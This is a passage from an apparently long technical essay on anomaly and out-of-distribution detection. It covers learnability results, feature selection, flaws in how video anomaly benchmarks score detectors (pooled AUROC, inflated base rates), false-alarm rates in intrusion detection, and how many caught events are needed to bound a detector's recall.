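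The likelihood ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *q* is the density of dangerous events, avoids the problem because a change of scale divides both densities by the same factor. But somebody has to guess *q*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses a one-dimensional example to show why the guess matters. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. A density model centred correctly on 0 has an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving its centre far to the left raises the AUROC to about 0.92, even though the model then fits the normal data very badly. The AUROC rises because the model now treats only high values as suspicious, which is right in this example because the anomalies are centred above the normal data.

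### What normal data alone can teach

Learning theory provides a more general way to ask whether ordinary recordings are enough. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of possible worlds, each with one distribution of normal data and one of out-of-distribution data. The algorithm is trained only on normal examples. Detection is defined as learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible for its class of detectors. The same algorithm must achieve this in every world in the set, at a rate fixed in advance.

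Detection is not learnable if we have to allow for every possible world. Suppose ordinary crowds have between zero and six people per square metre. In one world, dangerous events happen at densities between four and eight. In another, they happen between zero and two, perhaps because people have room to run. The best detector is different in each world, but the ordinary footage is identical, so we can't use it to choose between the detectors, however much we collect.

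This example relies on an overlap between normal and dangerous densities. Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. This happens when a class of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can label infinitely many inputs as normal, and contains, for every input, a detector that flags it. For standard fully connected neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible CIFAR-10 images, so no archive could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

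Fang and colleagues' positive results require more knowledge about which distributions are possible. If there are only finitely many normal distributions and the measurements are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each normal distribution, a single detector come close to the lowest possible error on both the normal data and every kind of OOD data that might accompany it. They say that detection is learnable for images whose content and style differ clearly from the normal ones, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

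Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, and disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when it is. But they describe a simple detector that works if every dangerous observation lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. The detector draws a ball of radius τ around each recorded normal point and raises an alarm for anything outside all the balls. No dangerous event can fall inside a ball, so recall is 100%. False alarms become rarer as more recordings cover the normal region.

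If the normal region has a known maximum size, Garov and Chaudhuri can also say in advance how many recordings are enough. Without that limit, the detector still works with enough recordings, but the number needed depends on the normal data. They prove similar results without the gap if there is no overlap and either the normal or the OOD density can't change too sharply from one point to the next.

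Even when a guarantee exists, it may require an enormous archive. Suppose the developer divides each feature's range into ten equal parts. Having one recording for every combination of parts takes 100 recordings with two features and ten billion with ten. Real data usually fill only some combinations, which is one reason detectors do better in practice than this count suggests.

Ordinary footage also can't show whether dangerous events differ from safe ones, or by how much. For crowds, that depends on which features the detector measures. The safe crowd in Pamplona and the deadly one in Duisburg both oscillated, so a detector that measured only whether a crowd oscillated could not tell them apart, however much footage it had. Adding the number of open exits might separate them, but somebody would have to know that exits matter.

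### Features that leave out the difference

Large pretrained networks may offer a way around this by supplying thousands of features that nobody had to think of. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors built on classifiers still don't test whether an input comes from a new distribution. Some test whether its features are far from those of the training images, and others test whether the classifier is unsure how to label it.

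One of its experiments trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested whether a distance-based detector would flag dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier didn't need features that separate cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so it represented dogs in almost exactly the same way as cats.

The researchers measured how much of the error comes from missing features by training an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both normal and OOD images. If even the oracle can't separate the two, the features probably don't contain the difference. They used ImageNet as the normal data and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of similar images from other categories, as the outliers. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on an internet-scale collection of images, the oracle's AUROC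 was below 95%. The researchers call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have used the same features better.

The remaining errors came largely from irrelevant features. When the researchers used their knowledge of the outliers to keep only the most useful directions in the feature space, a distance-based detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers worsened detection of others, so a developer with no examples of the dangerous event can't choose them this way.

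Detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty had different problems. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, they missed more than 60% of outliers on average when the false-positive rate was 5%. Classifiers are also unsure about ordinary images that contain several objects, and for these images the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets at the same 5% false-positive rate.

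Outliers that closely resemble the normal data (near outliers) are sometimes easier to detect than those that don't (far outliers). In the OpenOOD results for a standard classifier, near outliers were harder to detect than far ones on ImageNet-200 but slightly easier on CIFAR-100. An outlier that a person would call far can therefore be close to the normal data in the features a network has learned. A crowd crush seems likely to be a near outlier in most features, since the people, their clothes and the place are the same as in the safe crowd a few minutes earlier.

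Good evidence also supports feature-based methods. Hoshen describes a detector that learned only from human proteins and picked out virus proteins with an AUROC of 98.7%, using distances between features from a large pretrained protein model. Theory supports such detectors too, since Garov and Chaudhuri's method of drawing balls around normal examples is also distance-based and works when there is a gap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Its evidence is strongest against the idea that larger and larger networks will make the choice of features unnecessary, because errors on ImageNet-OOD shrank very slowly as networks grew.

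Hoshen reaches a similar conclusion with a "no free lunch" principle, based on the earlier finding that extra attributes make an anomaly in the relevant one harder to detect. A successful detector has to use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, even though the developer doesn't know which one that is. So no single set of features is best for every task.

Developers get around this by guessing which features will be unusual. For security video, Reiss and Hoshen guessed that anomalies would involve unusual objects, speeds or body poses. Their detector used only those features and achieved the best results at the time on three popular datasets. The same guess would work badly for a crowd crush in its early stages, when the camera shows ordinary objects (people) in an ordinary pose (upright), moving slowly. Another of Hoshen's examples is closer to the crowd problem.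 If every picture in a dataset should show two screws, two washers and two nuts, a picture with one washer and three nuts contains only normal parts, so a detector has to measure the combination of parts to notice the anomaly.

### Rarity and separability

A very rare event can still be hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) treats rarity and separability as separate properties. Rarity is the share of anomalies in the data. Separability is how accurately a classifier trained on labelled examples can distinguish anomalies from normal data using the chosen features. Emmott and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction between the relative frequency of anomalies and their "point difficulty".

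Which method is suitable depends on how common anomalies are and how far they lie from normal data. If anomalies are common, a classifier can learn what they look like. If they are rare but lie far outside the normal data, measuring their distance from it works well. Detection is hardest when anomalies are both rare and mixed in with normal data. Grosso and colleagues expect this case to become more important, because better models of normal data will account for the signals that are easy to separate and leave the difficult ones.

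Their own method, SPARKER, looks for small excesses across a batch of data instead of judging each observation separately. It compares the batch with a reference sample known to be free of anomalies, using a handful of bell-shaped functions to locate regions where the batch has too many or too few points. It repeats the comparison on batches drawn from the reference sample to measure how large a difference chance would produce. A hundred slightly odd observations in the same region can therefore raise an alarm even if none would individually.

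A batch method could help with a danger that produces many observations, such as a crowd that a camera measures at hundreds of points for several minutes, but only if the danger changes the distribution of the measured features. It would help little with an event that adds just one ordinary-looking entry to a log, such as an employee stealing a single file with everyday commands.

Grosso and colleagues point out that a developer can measure rarity and separability only with known anomalies. Before the first disaster, the developer can be fairly sure that the event is rare but can only argue about whether it is separable.

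### The walking-speed detector on a crowded ramp

Whether a dangerous event can be separated from normal ones depends on what the detector measures. The walking-speed detector in the station hall would flag a packed crowd shuffling at 0.3 metres per second, because people there rarely walk so slowly.

Suppose an engineer retrains the detector on data from a festival ramp, where people normally shuffle. Average speed there follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.10. One afternoon, the density rises to seven people per square metre, with local speeds between 0.22 and 0.38 metres per second and an average of 0.30. These figures gave a crowd pressure of 0.0224/s² in the earlier calculation, just above the level at which the Hajj crowd became turbulent. The detector gives this crowd its lowest possible anomaly score because the average speed equals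 the mean for the ramp.

Measuring density as well as speed solves the problem on this ramp. If ordinary density has a mean of two people per square metre and a standard deviation of 0.8, seven people per square metre is 6.25 standard deviations above the mean. The squared deviations for speed and density add up to 0² + 6.25², or about 39. If the two features are independent and follow bell curves, an alarm set to go off for 1% of ordinary observations has a threshold of about 9.2, so the detector easily catches the crowd.

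The result also depends on which recordings count as normal. At a festival where the ordinary density is six people per square metre, with the same standard deviation, a density of seven is only 1.25 standard deviations above normal and raises no alarm. The engineer could add the variance of velocity to the detector, which would help if ordinary crowds at that festival moved smoothly. It might not help in Pamplona, because the safe crowd there swayed every year.

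### How to check the assumption for a particular danger

An engineer with recordings of even a few real events can test whether a danger looks unusual. The engineer should first choose the features, the units and the ordinary recordings, then compare the real events' scores with those of ordinary observations from similar places and times. For example, if an event happened at a festival, a high score compared with an empty street would prove little.

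If the real events don't stand out, an oracle like the one in the ImageNet experiments can help explain why. The engineer trains a classifier on the same features, using labelled events from some places, and tests it on events from others. If the classifier does well, the features contain the information needed to distinguish the events, but the normality model isn't using it, perhaps because of irrelevant features or poorly chosen units. If a reasonably flexible classifier also fails, the engineer probably needs to measure something else, although the classifier might have had too few events to learn from.

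The test is also worth repeating in other sensible units. If a crush ranks among the most anomalous 0.1% of observations in people per square metre but looks ordinary in square metres per person, its ranking does not justify relying on the density rule alone. The engineer would need a reason to prefer one scale, such as evidence that it follows the force on people's bodies more closely.

If nobody has recorded an event, engineers may still be able to predict its measurements from physics or from knowledge of how a machine fails. They can then count how often ordinary recordings reach the predicted values. If ordinary recordings regularly reach them, as those of safe crowds in Pamplona seem to for crowd pressure, a normality model will miss the danger in those features. If they never do, the danger should look unusual, provided that the prediction is right and the recordings cover the full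 range of ordinary conditions.

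## Do video benchmark scores show that rare events are caught?

Public video benchmarks test whether a detector gives anomalies higher scores than ordinary footage, and the results are often impressive. On two of the oldest, UCSD Ped2 and CUHK Avenue, detectors that learn only from normal video have little room left to improve, according to Gao and colleagues. These results are good evidence that such detectors can detect a cyclist on a footpath, but much weaker evidence that they would detect a crowd crush, partly because of what the benchmarks contain and partly because of how researchers calculate the benchmark scores.

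### What counts as an anomaly

| Benchmark | Videos | Anomalies | Where the anomalies come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 28 | Cyclists, skateboarders and vehicles among pedestrians | One fixed overhead camera |
| CUHK Avenue | 37 | Running, throwing things, unfamiliar objects | Staged at one location |
| ShanghaiTech | 437 | Fighting, robbery, cycling in pedestrian areas | Staged at 13 places on a campus |
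| UCF-Crime | 1,900 | 13 kinds of crime and accident | Surveillance videos from the internet |
| XD-Violence | 4,754 | Six kinds, mostly violence | Films and online videos |
| NWPU Campus | 547 | 28 kinds, some anomalous only in certain places | Volunteers at 43 places on a campus |
| MSAD | 720 | 55 kinds, including fights, falls, floods and fires | Online surveillance videos of 14 kinds of place |

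Many of the anomalies in older benchmarks are harmless breaches of a local rule. *Track Any Anomalous Object* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UCSD Ped2 as normal pedestrian activity interrupted by bikes, skateboards and vehicles. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) calls some of Avenue's anomalies, such as throwing paper, unrealistic. ShanghaiTech's anomalies were staged, according to *CLAWS* (2020). For NWPU Campus, more than 30 volunteers performed both normal and abnormal activities, according to *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024).

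Sultani and colleagues built UCF-Crime to be more realistic. They chose events that matter for public safety, such as robbery, arson and road accidents, and searched YouTube and LiveLeak in several languages. They discarded videos in which the anomaly was unclear, which makes the labels more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases. They kept 950 real surveillance videos of these events and added 950 normal ones. MSAD covers a wider range of places and dangers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* because most earlier benchmarks covered a single kind of place and almost only human behaviour.

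UCF-Crime's 13 classes do not include a crowd crush, and neither do the examples that researchers give for the other six benchmarks, although one of MSAD's many types may come close. The nearest substitute is perhaps UMN, an older set of five staged videos in which people walk around and then suddenly run in different directions. But people in a crush can hardly move, so a detector that recognises a scattering crowd may not recognise a crush. Harmless gatherings can also cause false alarms. The detector that Sultani and colleagues trained on UCF-Crime raised one when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race.

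### How common anomalies are in the tests

Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Frames to Events*, counted the frames in four test sets, including two further collections of human behaviour, CHAD and HuVAD. Dividing the anomalous frames by the total gives these shares:

| Test set | Normal frames | Anomalous frames | Share anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWPU Campus | 318,793 | 65,266 | 17.0% |
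| HuVAD | 694,415 | 225,075 | 24.5% |
| ShanghaiTech | 24,077 | 16,714 | 41.0% |
| CHAD | 67,303 | 59,172 | 46.8% |

A real surveillance camera records far fewer anomalies. If a camera recorded one dangerous minute a year, about 0.0002% of its footage would be anomalous. The share in NWPU Campus is nearly 90,000 times as high.

The high shares of anomalies make average precision look better than it would in use. A detector that guesses at random has an average precision equal to the share of anomalies, so it would score about 0.41 on ShanghaiTech and 0.000002 on the invented camera. STG-NF, a detector that analyses people's poses, scored 0.838 on ShanghaiTech, about twice the score for guessing. On HuVAD it scored 0.252, barely above the 0.245 for guessing.

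AUROC avoids this problem, but in video it has a different weakness.

### What a pooled AUROC measures

Most studies put the frames from all test videos into one pool before calculating AUROC. The calculation then compares each anomalous frame with normal frames from the same video and from all the others. Song and Lee (2026), in *Look Inside Each Video*, separated these two kinds of comparison. If video *i* has *a*ᵢ anomalous and *n*ᵢ normal frames, and all the videos together have *A* anomalous and *N* normal frames, then

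pooled AUROC = *w* · within-video AUROC + (1 − *w*) · cross-video AUROC,

where *w* = Σ *a*ᵢ*n*ᵢ/(*AN*) is the share of pairs in which both frames come from the same video.

Suppose a test has only two videos, and a detector gives each second a score. One video is 10 seconds long and shows a fight in its last 4 seconds. The other shows 90 seconds of a quiet street. Pairing each of the 4 anomalous seconds with each of the 96 normal ones gives 4 × 96 = 384 pairs. Both seconds come from the fight video in only 4 × 6 = 24 of these pairs, or 6.25%.

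Now suppose the detector gives every second of the fight video a score of 0.9 and every second of the street video 0.1. These scores can't be used to tell when the fight starts, but they rank all 360 cross-video pairs correctly and get half credit for the 24 ties, so the pooled AUROC is (360 + 12)/384 = 96.9%. Even if the detector scored every normal second of the fight video above every second of the fight itself, its pooled AUROC would be 93.75%, as long as all those seconds still scored higher than the street video.

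A detector can also have a high within-video AUROC and a low pooled AUROC. Suppose it gives the fight 0.4 and the rest of that video 0.2, but gives the whole street video 0.5 because trees are moving in the wind. Its within-video AUROC is 100% and its pooled AUROC is 6.25%. An operator who set a separate threshold for each camera could catch the fight with no false alarms.

With hundreds of videos, *w* is tiny. Adding nine copies of every video to the test would multiply the number of within-video pairs by ten but the total number of pairs by a hundred, so *w* would fall to a tenth of its value. In the four benchmarks that Song and Lee studied most closely, *w* was between 0.071% and 0.388%. If the cross-video AUROC stayed the same, raising the within-video AUROC from 50% (chance) to 100% would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.2 percentage points.

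Song and Lee then trained classifiers that gave each video a single score, and copied that score to all its frames. This makes the within-video AUROC exactly 50%. They also calculated the highest pooled AUROC that any such classifier could reach if it were given the true share of anomalous frames in each test video.

| Benchmark | Pairs within one video | Best trained classifier with one score per video | Highest possible with one score per video |
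|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 0.140% | 97.18% | 98.35% |
| UCF-Crime | 0.388% | 81.40% | 92.95% |
| XD-Violence | 0.071% | 90.78% | 95.46% |
| MSAD | 0.206% | 89.76% | 96.90% |

The ShanghaiTech result is so high because this version of the test set has 155 entirely normal videos and only 44 with anomalies. (Researchers rearranged the original dataset so they could train on labelled anomalous videos.) Most normal frames come from the entirely normal videos, so a classifier can label most of them correctly just by recognising those videos.

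Song and Lee found that established detectors score almost as well without information about when an anomaly occurs. They trained five methods with two kinds of visual features on the four benchmarks, three times each, for a total of 120 runs. They then replaced every frame's score with the average score for its video, which removes all information about timing. The median run kept 98.8% of its margin above the 50% expected from guessing, and 116 of the 120 runs kept at least 90%. For example, a method called CLIP-TSA fell from 84.03% to 80.77% on UCF-Crime, so it kept about 90% of its margin.

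The pooled score can also hide large differences between detectors. On ShanghaiTech, CLIP-TSA and RTFM used the same visual features and had similar pooled scores, 97.74% and 96.05%. Within videos, CLIP-TSA scored 82.59% and RTFM scored 44.99%, slightly worse than guessing. Song and Lee compared 180 pairs of detector configurations across the four benchmarks, and within-video AUROC reversed the pooled ranking in 78 of them.

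Comparisons between videos have practical value. A control room that uses one threshold for 100 cameras needs quiet streets to score lower than fights, and a program that picks out the right clips from an archive saves a lot of viewing. But live footage doesn't come in short clips already cut around an event, and a classifier that needs the whole video can't raise an alarm until the video ends. Where the anomalous and normal videos come from separate internet searches, as in UCF-Crime, a classifier might also learn differences between the places or cameras that have nothing to do with danger.

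If a benchmark for crowd crushes combined clips of disasters with ordinary street scenes, a detector could get a nearly perfect pooled AUROC by recognising any dense crowd. It would then raise an alarm at Pamplona's densely crowded San Fermín festival every year, even when no crush occurred.

### Some detectors do find the right moment

Several detectors that learn only from normal video do much better than might be expected from this criticism. Song and Lee's own detector, TrajVAD-P, analyses people's poses and paths. On the original ShanghaiTech test, where all 107 videos contain an anomaly, its pooled AUROC was 88.59% and its within-video AUROC was 91.58%. UniVAD, a competing method, reached 92.22% within videos, so the strong results are not limited to Song and Lee's detector.

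The pooled score is also more informative on this version of the test. A detector that gave every frame in a video the same score could reach at most 75.78%, so TrajVAD-P must have distinguished frames within videos to reach 88.59%. When Song and Lee replaced each frame's score with the average for its video, the pooled score fell to 61.92%.

CLIP-TSA and TrajVAD-P were also compared on the 44 videos that both versions of the ShanghaiTech test share. CLIP-TSA, whose training included labelled anomalous videos, had a pooled AUROC of 68.58% and a within-video AUROC of 82.13%. TrajVAD-P, which learned from normal video alone, scored 89.66% and 93.17%. This strongly supports normality models, but the two detectors also use different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

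This success is much less certain to carry over to crowds. ShanghaiTech's anomalies include cycling and fighting, which change people's poses and paths. A person in a developing crush may stand upright and move slowly, and other people may hide most of their body. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* identifies such occlusion as a difficulty in crowded scenes and warns that pose-based detectors need accurate pose estimates.

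Language-based detectors might generalise better. Gao and colleagues argue that these detectors draw on broad knowledge from pretraining and can judge what an event means, while older networks mostly learn the visual features of one dataset. The within-video results are promising but uneven. LAVAD, a 2024 system that rates captions of video frames, scored a within-video AUROC of 61.75% on UCF-Crime and 64.78% on XD-Violence. The newer VADTree scored 74.17% and 80.80% on the same datasets. AnomalyRuler, which applies rules to descriptions of frames, reached 87.30% on ShanghaiTech in its full version but only 64.54% on Avenue.

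In *TAU-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six recent vision-language models recognised between 89% and 98% of anomalous videos, and the times they gave overlapped well with the labelled times. But a model that called every video anomalous would recognise 100%, and the results include no false-positive rate to rule this out. The videos were also unusually clear examples, because the researchers kept 1,118 of 4,448 candidates, discarding those with unresolved ambiguity.

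### From frames to alarms

A guard responds to events, but a detector that ranks frames fairly well can still produce a useless list of events. For example, its score might repeatedly cross the threshold during one fight and set off ten alarms. Rashvand and colleagues therefore joined consecutive flagged frames into events and compared these with the labelled events. They measured the match by temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the time two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If a fight lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the alarm from second 15 to second 25, they share 5 seconds and cover 15, so the tIoU is 0.33.

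The table gives the range across three detectors that analyse human poses (STG-NF, SPARTA and TS-GAD). Event precision and recall use a lenient overlap threshold of 0.2 temporal intersection over union (tIoU), and the F1 score is averaged over thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Benchmark | Frame-level AUROC | Event precision | Event recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 81–87% | 58–65% | 91–92% | 0.60–0.69 |
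| HuVAD | 52–65% | 35–40% | 64–74% | 0.32–0.37 |
| CHAD | 55–57% | 18–26% | 64–72% | 0.17–0.26 |
| NWPU Campus | 62–64% | 9.6–10.0% | 54–62% | 0.11 |

On NWPU Campus, all three detectors had an event precision just below 10%. STG-NF found 78 of the 137 events, and its precision of 9.55% implies that it raised about 817 alarms. Roughly 739 of them were false, or one for every 520 frames. At 25 frames per second, a guard would get a false alarm about every 20 seconds.

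The choice of threshold explains part of this. Rashvand and colleagues set it so that the detector missed the same percentage of anomalous frames as it wrongly flagged of normal frames. On NWPU Campus, that was about 41%, far too high for practical use. They also tried a stricter threshold meant to reduce false alarms, but event precision fell to between 7% and 9%. Both thresholds relied on labelled test results.

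Event precision also depends on how often events occur. The frame-level scores on HuVAD and NWPU Campus are similar, but HuVAD has an event for every 544 frames and NWPU Campus has one for every 2,803. An alarm raised at random is therefore much more likely to coincide with an event on HuVAD. Events are rarer still on real cameras, so the same detectors would have even lower precision there.

These results may understate how well video detectors in general perform. All three methods analyse poses, but some anomalies in NWPU Campus depend on the place, and a skeleton doesn't show whether cycling is allowed there. Under the matching rule, useful alarms can also count as false. If an alarm overlaps only the last two seconds of a ten-second fight, it counts as false and the fight counts as missed, even though a guard who looked at the screen would have seen the fight. An alarm ten minutes before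 a crush, when people could still be saved, would also count as false because it wouldn't overlap the crush.

A detector can also get a good event score without finding when the anomaly happens. Song and Lee found that on MSAD, treating each whole video as one event gave a better average precision than the detector's own intervals in 29 of 30 training runs. MSAD's videos average only about 621 frames, so an anomaly often fills much of the video. On the other three benchmarks, the detectors' own intervals usually did better.

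### False-alarm rates and unfamiliar cameras

Few studies report how many false alarms their detector raises. Song and Lee surveyed 113 papers published between 2018 and 2026. All but one reported frame-level AUROC or average precision, but only eight reported a false-alarm rate. None of the eight covered detectors that learn from normal video alone.

One exception is the study by Sultani and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, their method had a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on normal test videos, compared with 3.1% and 27.2% for two older methods that modelled only normal behaviour. If false alarms took up 1.9% of a day's footage, they would total about 27 minutes per camera. A low rate is hard to interpret without the recall at the same threshold, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero. Song and Lee cite a 2026 study by Acharya and colleagues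 that measures detection at specified false-positive rates, which is closer to what an operator needs.

Tests on unfamiliar cameras are more common, and the results are poor. Zhu and colleagues trained an existing detector on seven ShanghaiTech cameras and tested it on five others from the same campus. The detector can adapt to a new camera using a few samples, but its pooled AUROC ranged from 26.51% to 78.36% and averaged 53.9%. Training it on the more varied MSAD videos instead raised the average on the same five cameras to 62.7%. Their own method, also trained on MSAD, averaged 65.7%. More varied training data therefore helped more than the new method did, although both averages are still low and newer detectors may do better.

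Benchmarks differ in what they count as normal. ShanghaiTech labels cycling and driving as anomalies, which Zhu and colleagues consider unrealistic and blame for their detector's weaker performance on one camera. A single score can't fit both a pedestrian campus and an ordinary street, so an operator has to specify what is normal at each site or let the detector learn it from local footage.

Scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare when they come from different test videos. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (2026) reports results on a hand-picked part of NWPU Campus and states that they are not directly comparable with scores on the full test set.

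### A test that would settle the question

Like a convincing test of simulated examples, a better benchmark for rare dangerous events would need footage of real disasters and of dense but safe crowds, with thresholds set on ordinary footage alone. It would also need long, continuous recordings from fixed cameras, with anomalies left at their natural frequency and as much footage as possible from the hours before anybody was hurt.

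Researchers might set each camera's threshold to allow one false alarm a week. They would then report the share of each kind of dangerous event that raised an alarm, and how much time remained to prevent harm. An alarm would count as correct if it came when the danger was already developing but early enough to act on. NWPU Campus is a step in this direction because it also tests anticipation. For instance, the detector in *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (2026) scores a short period that has not happened yet.

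The benchmark should also include two very simple baselines. One would give every frame of a video the same score, and the other would raise an alarm whenever density passed a fixed limit. A complicated detector that can't beat both hasn't been shown to recognise the danger.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the kinds of event in the test, as *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* points out for benchmarks in general. But for crowd crushes, a few long recordings could be more informative than thousands of short clips. At the Love Parade, for example, researchers could compare footage of the ramp after 16:34, when irregular motion was visible, with footage of the same ramp earlier that afternoon. A detector that had only learned to recognise the ramp would do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

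## How rarity swamps alarms and hides misses

A test that leaves anomalies at their natural frequency is much harder to pass, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The result is also harder to interpret, because a detector tested on only a few real events has had few chances to miss one.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Let *π* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* observations, *πN* are real events, and *rπN* of these raise an alarm. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are ordinary, and *f*(1 − *π*)*N* of them raise an alarm too. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule for this case:

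precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Suppose a camera's footage is divided into one-minute windows, and one in every million shows a dangerous event, or about one every two years. In a million windows, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The table shows how these numbers change as the false-positive rate falls and recall stays at 99%.

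| False-positive rate | False alarms per million windows | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 50% |

Half the alarms are real when the false-positive rate *f* equals *rπ*/(1 − *π*), where *r* is recall and *π* is the fraction of cases that are dangerous. Here that rate is almost exactly one in a million. Better recall hardly helps, because raising it from 99% to 100% at a 1% false-positive rate would still leave about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

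A detector can still achieve high precision when events are rare. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, points out that a detector that ranks every real case above every ordinary one has an average precision of 1 at any base rate. Researchers can also correct for the inflated base rates in their test sets. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, does this by putting a realistic base rate into the formula above.

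### Twenty-six years of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers recognized this problem early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, the false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are real.

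Axelsson thought that a security officer would soon ignore such a system. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He then compared his requirement with published results. The false-positive rates of the anomaly detectors were at least ten times too high, while some detectors that looked for known attacks came close. (He had found only one suitable report on anomaly detectors, so this was thin evidence.)

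Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why anomaly detection was still rare in working networks when machine learning had succeeded elsewhere. One reason they gave is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them. Errors also do more harm than they do in recommending books, because an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, and good test data are scarce. An alarm indicates only that something is abnormal, so the analyst must still work out whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood threat.

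Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, estimated that the false-positive rate had improved tenfold at best in about 20 years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. At a large site receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, wrongly flagging 0.37% of data packets would cause about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can check 12 an hour, every shift would need about 37,000 analysts. These figures exaggerate the problem for systems that judge whole sessions instead of packets, as Erbacher partly concedes, but such systems would still have to reduce the number of alarms by a factor of thousands.

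Researchers can misjudge a detector if they look only at AUROC, which averages over false-positive rates that no operator would accept. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compared Kitsune, a detector built from many autoencoders, with a simple rule based on a boxplot. The two had similar AUROC scores, but the simple rule did better at low false-positive rates.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a simulation of a large company's network with about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale allowed each detector ten false alarms a day, about one per 41,500 events, which is not far from Axelsson's requirement. Within this limit, models of each user's and machine's normal behaviour found only 7% of attacks. A system that combined these models with tuned rules, and added up the evidence about connected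 people and machines, found 71%.

But much of the combined system's success came from rules written for particular attacks. Its recall was 97% on the kinds of attack that existed when the rules were tuned and 30% on ten kinds added afterwards. On real login records from another network, Canale's detectors found the intruders within their limit only once, because an intruder's first login to a machine looked like millions of legitimate first logins. The base-rate problem seems manageable for familiar attacks in a well-instrumented network but largely unsolved for new ones.

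### Ten catches out of ten

An operator can count false alarms on any ordinary day, but can count misses only if real events occur and somebody finds out about them. Suppose a detector has caught all ten of the events on which researchers tested it. If its true recall is *r*, the chance of ten catches in a row is *r*¹⁰. This chance is 5% when

*r* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

A lower recall would make the perfect record even less likely, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence only that recall is above about 74%. Showing that it is above 95% takes 59 catches in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05. If the detector misses one event, 93 events are needed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same bound in terms of failures. By that bound, showing 99% recall takes 299 catches without a miss.

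With about 12 serious crowd accidents a year worldwide, collecting 59 would take nearly five years, even if a camera recorded every one. The events also have to be typical of those the detector will face, and they have to be independent, so 59 clips of the Love Parade disaster would count as one event.

When events are rare enough, checking footage that raised no alarm is unlikely to reveal misses. Suppose guards review 10,000 randomly chosen minutes without an alarm from the camera in the first example. Even if the detector misses every event, they have about a 1% chance of finding one. They are therefore almost equally likely to find no misses whether the detector catches every event or none. For the same reason, alarm counts, such as those from French camera trials, can be used to calculate precision, but calculating recall also requires an independent record of the events.

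Such a record exists for crowd crushes because people are injured. It may not exist for secret data theft, where a day with a missed theft looks the same as a day without one.

### The rule of three

If no event has occurred at all, statistics can still limit how common it might be. Suppose each of *n* independent observations has a chance *p* of being a real event. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

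*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

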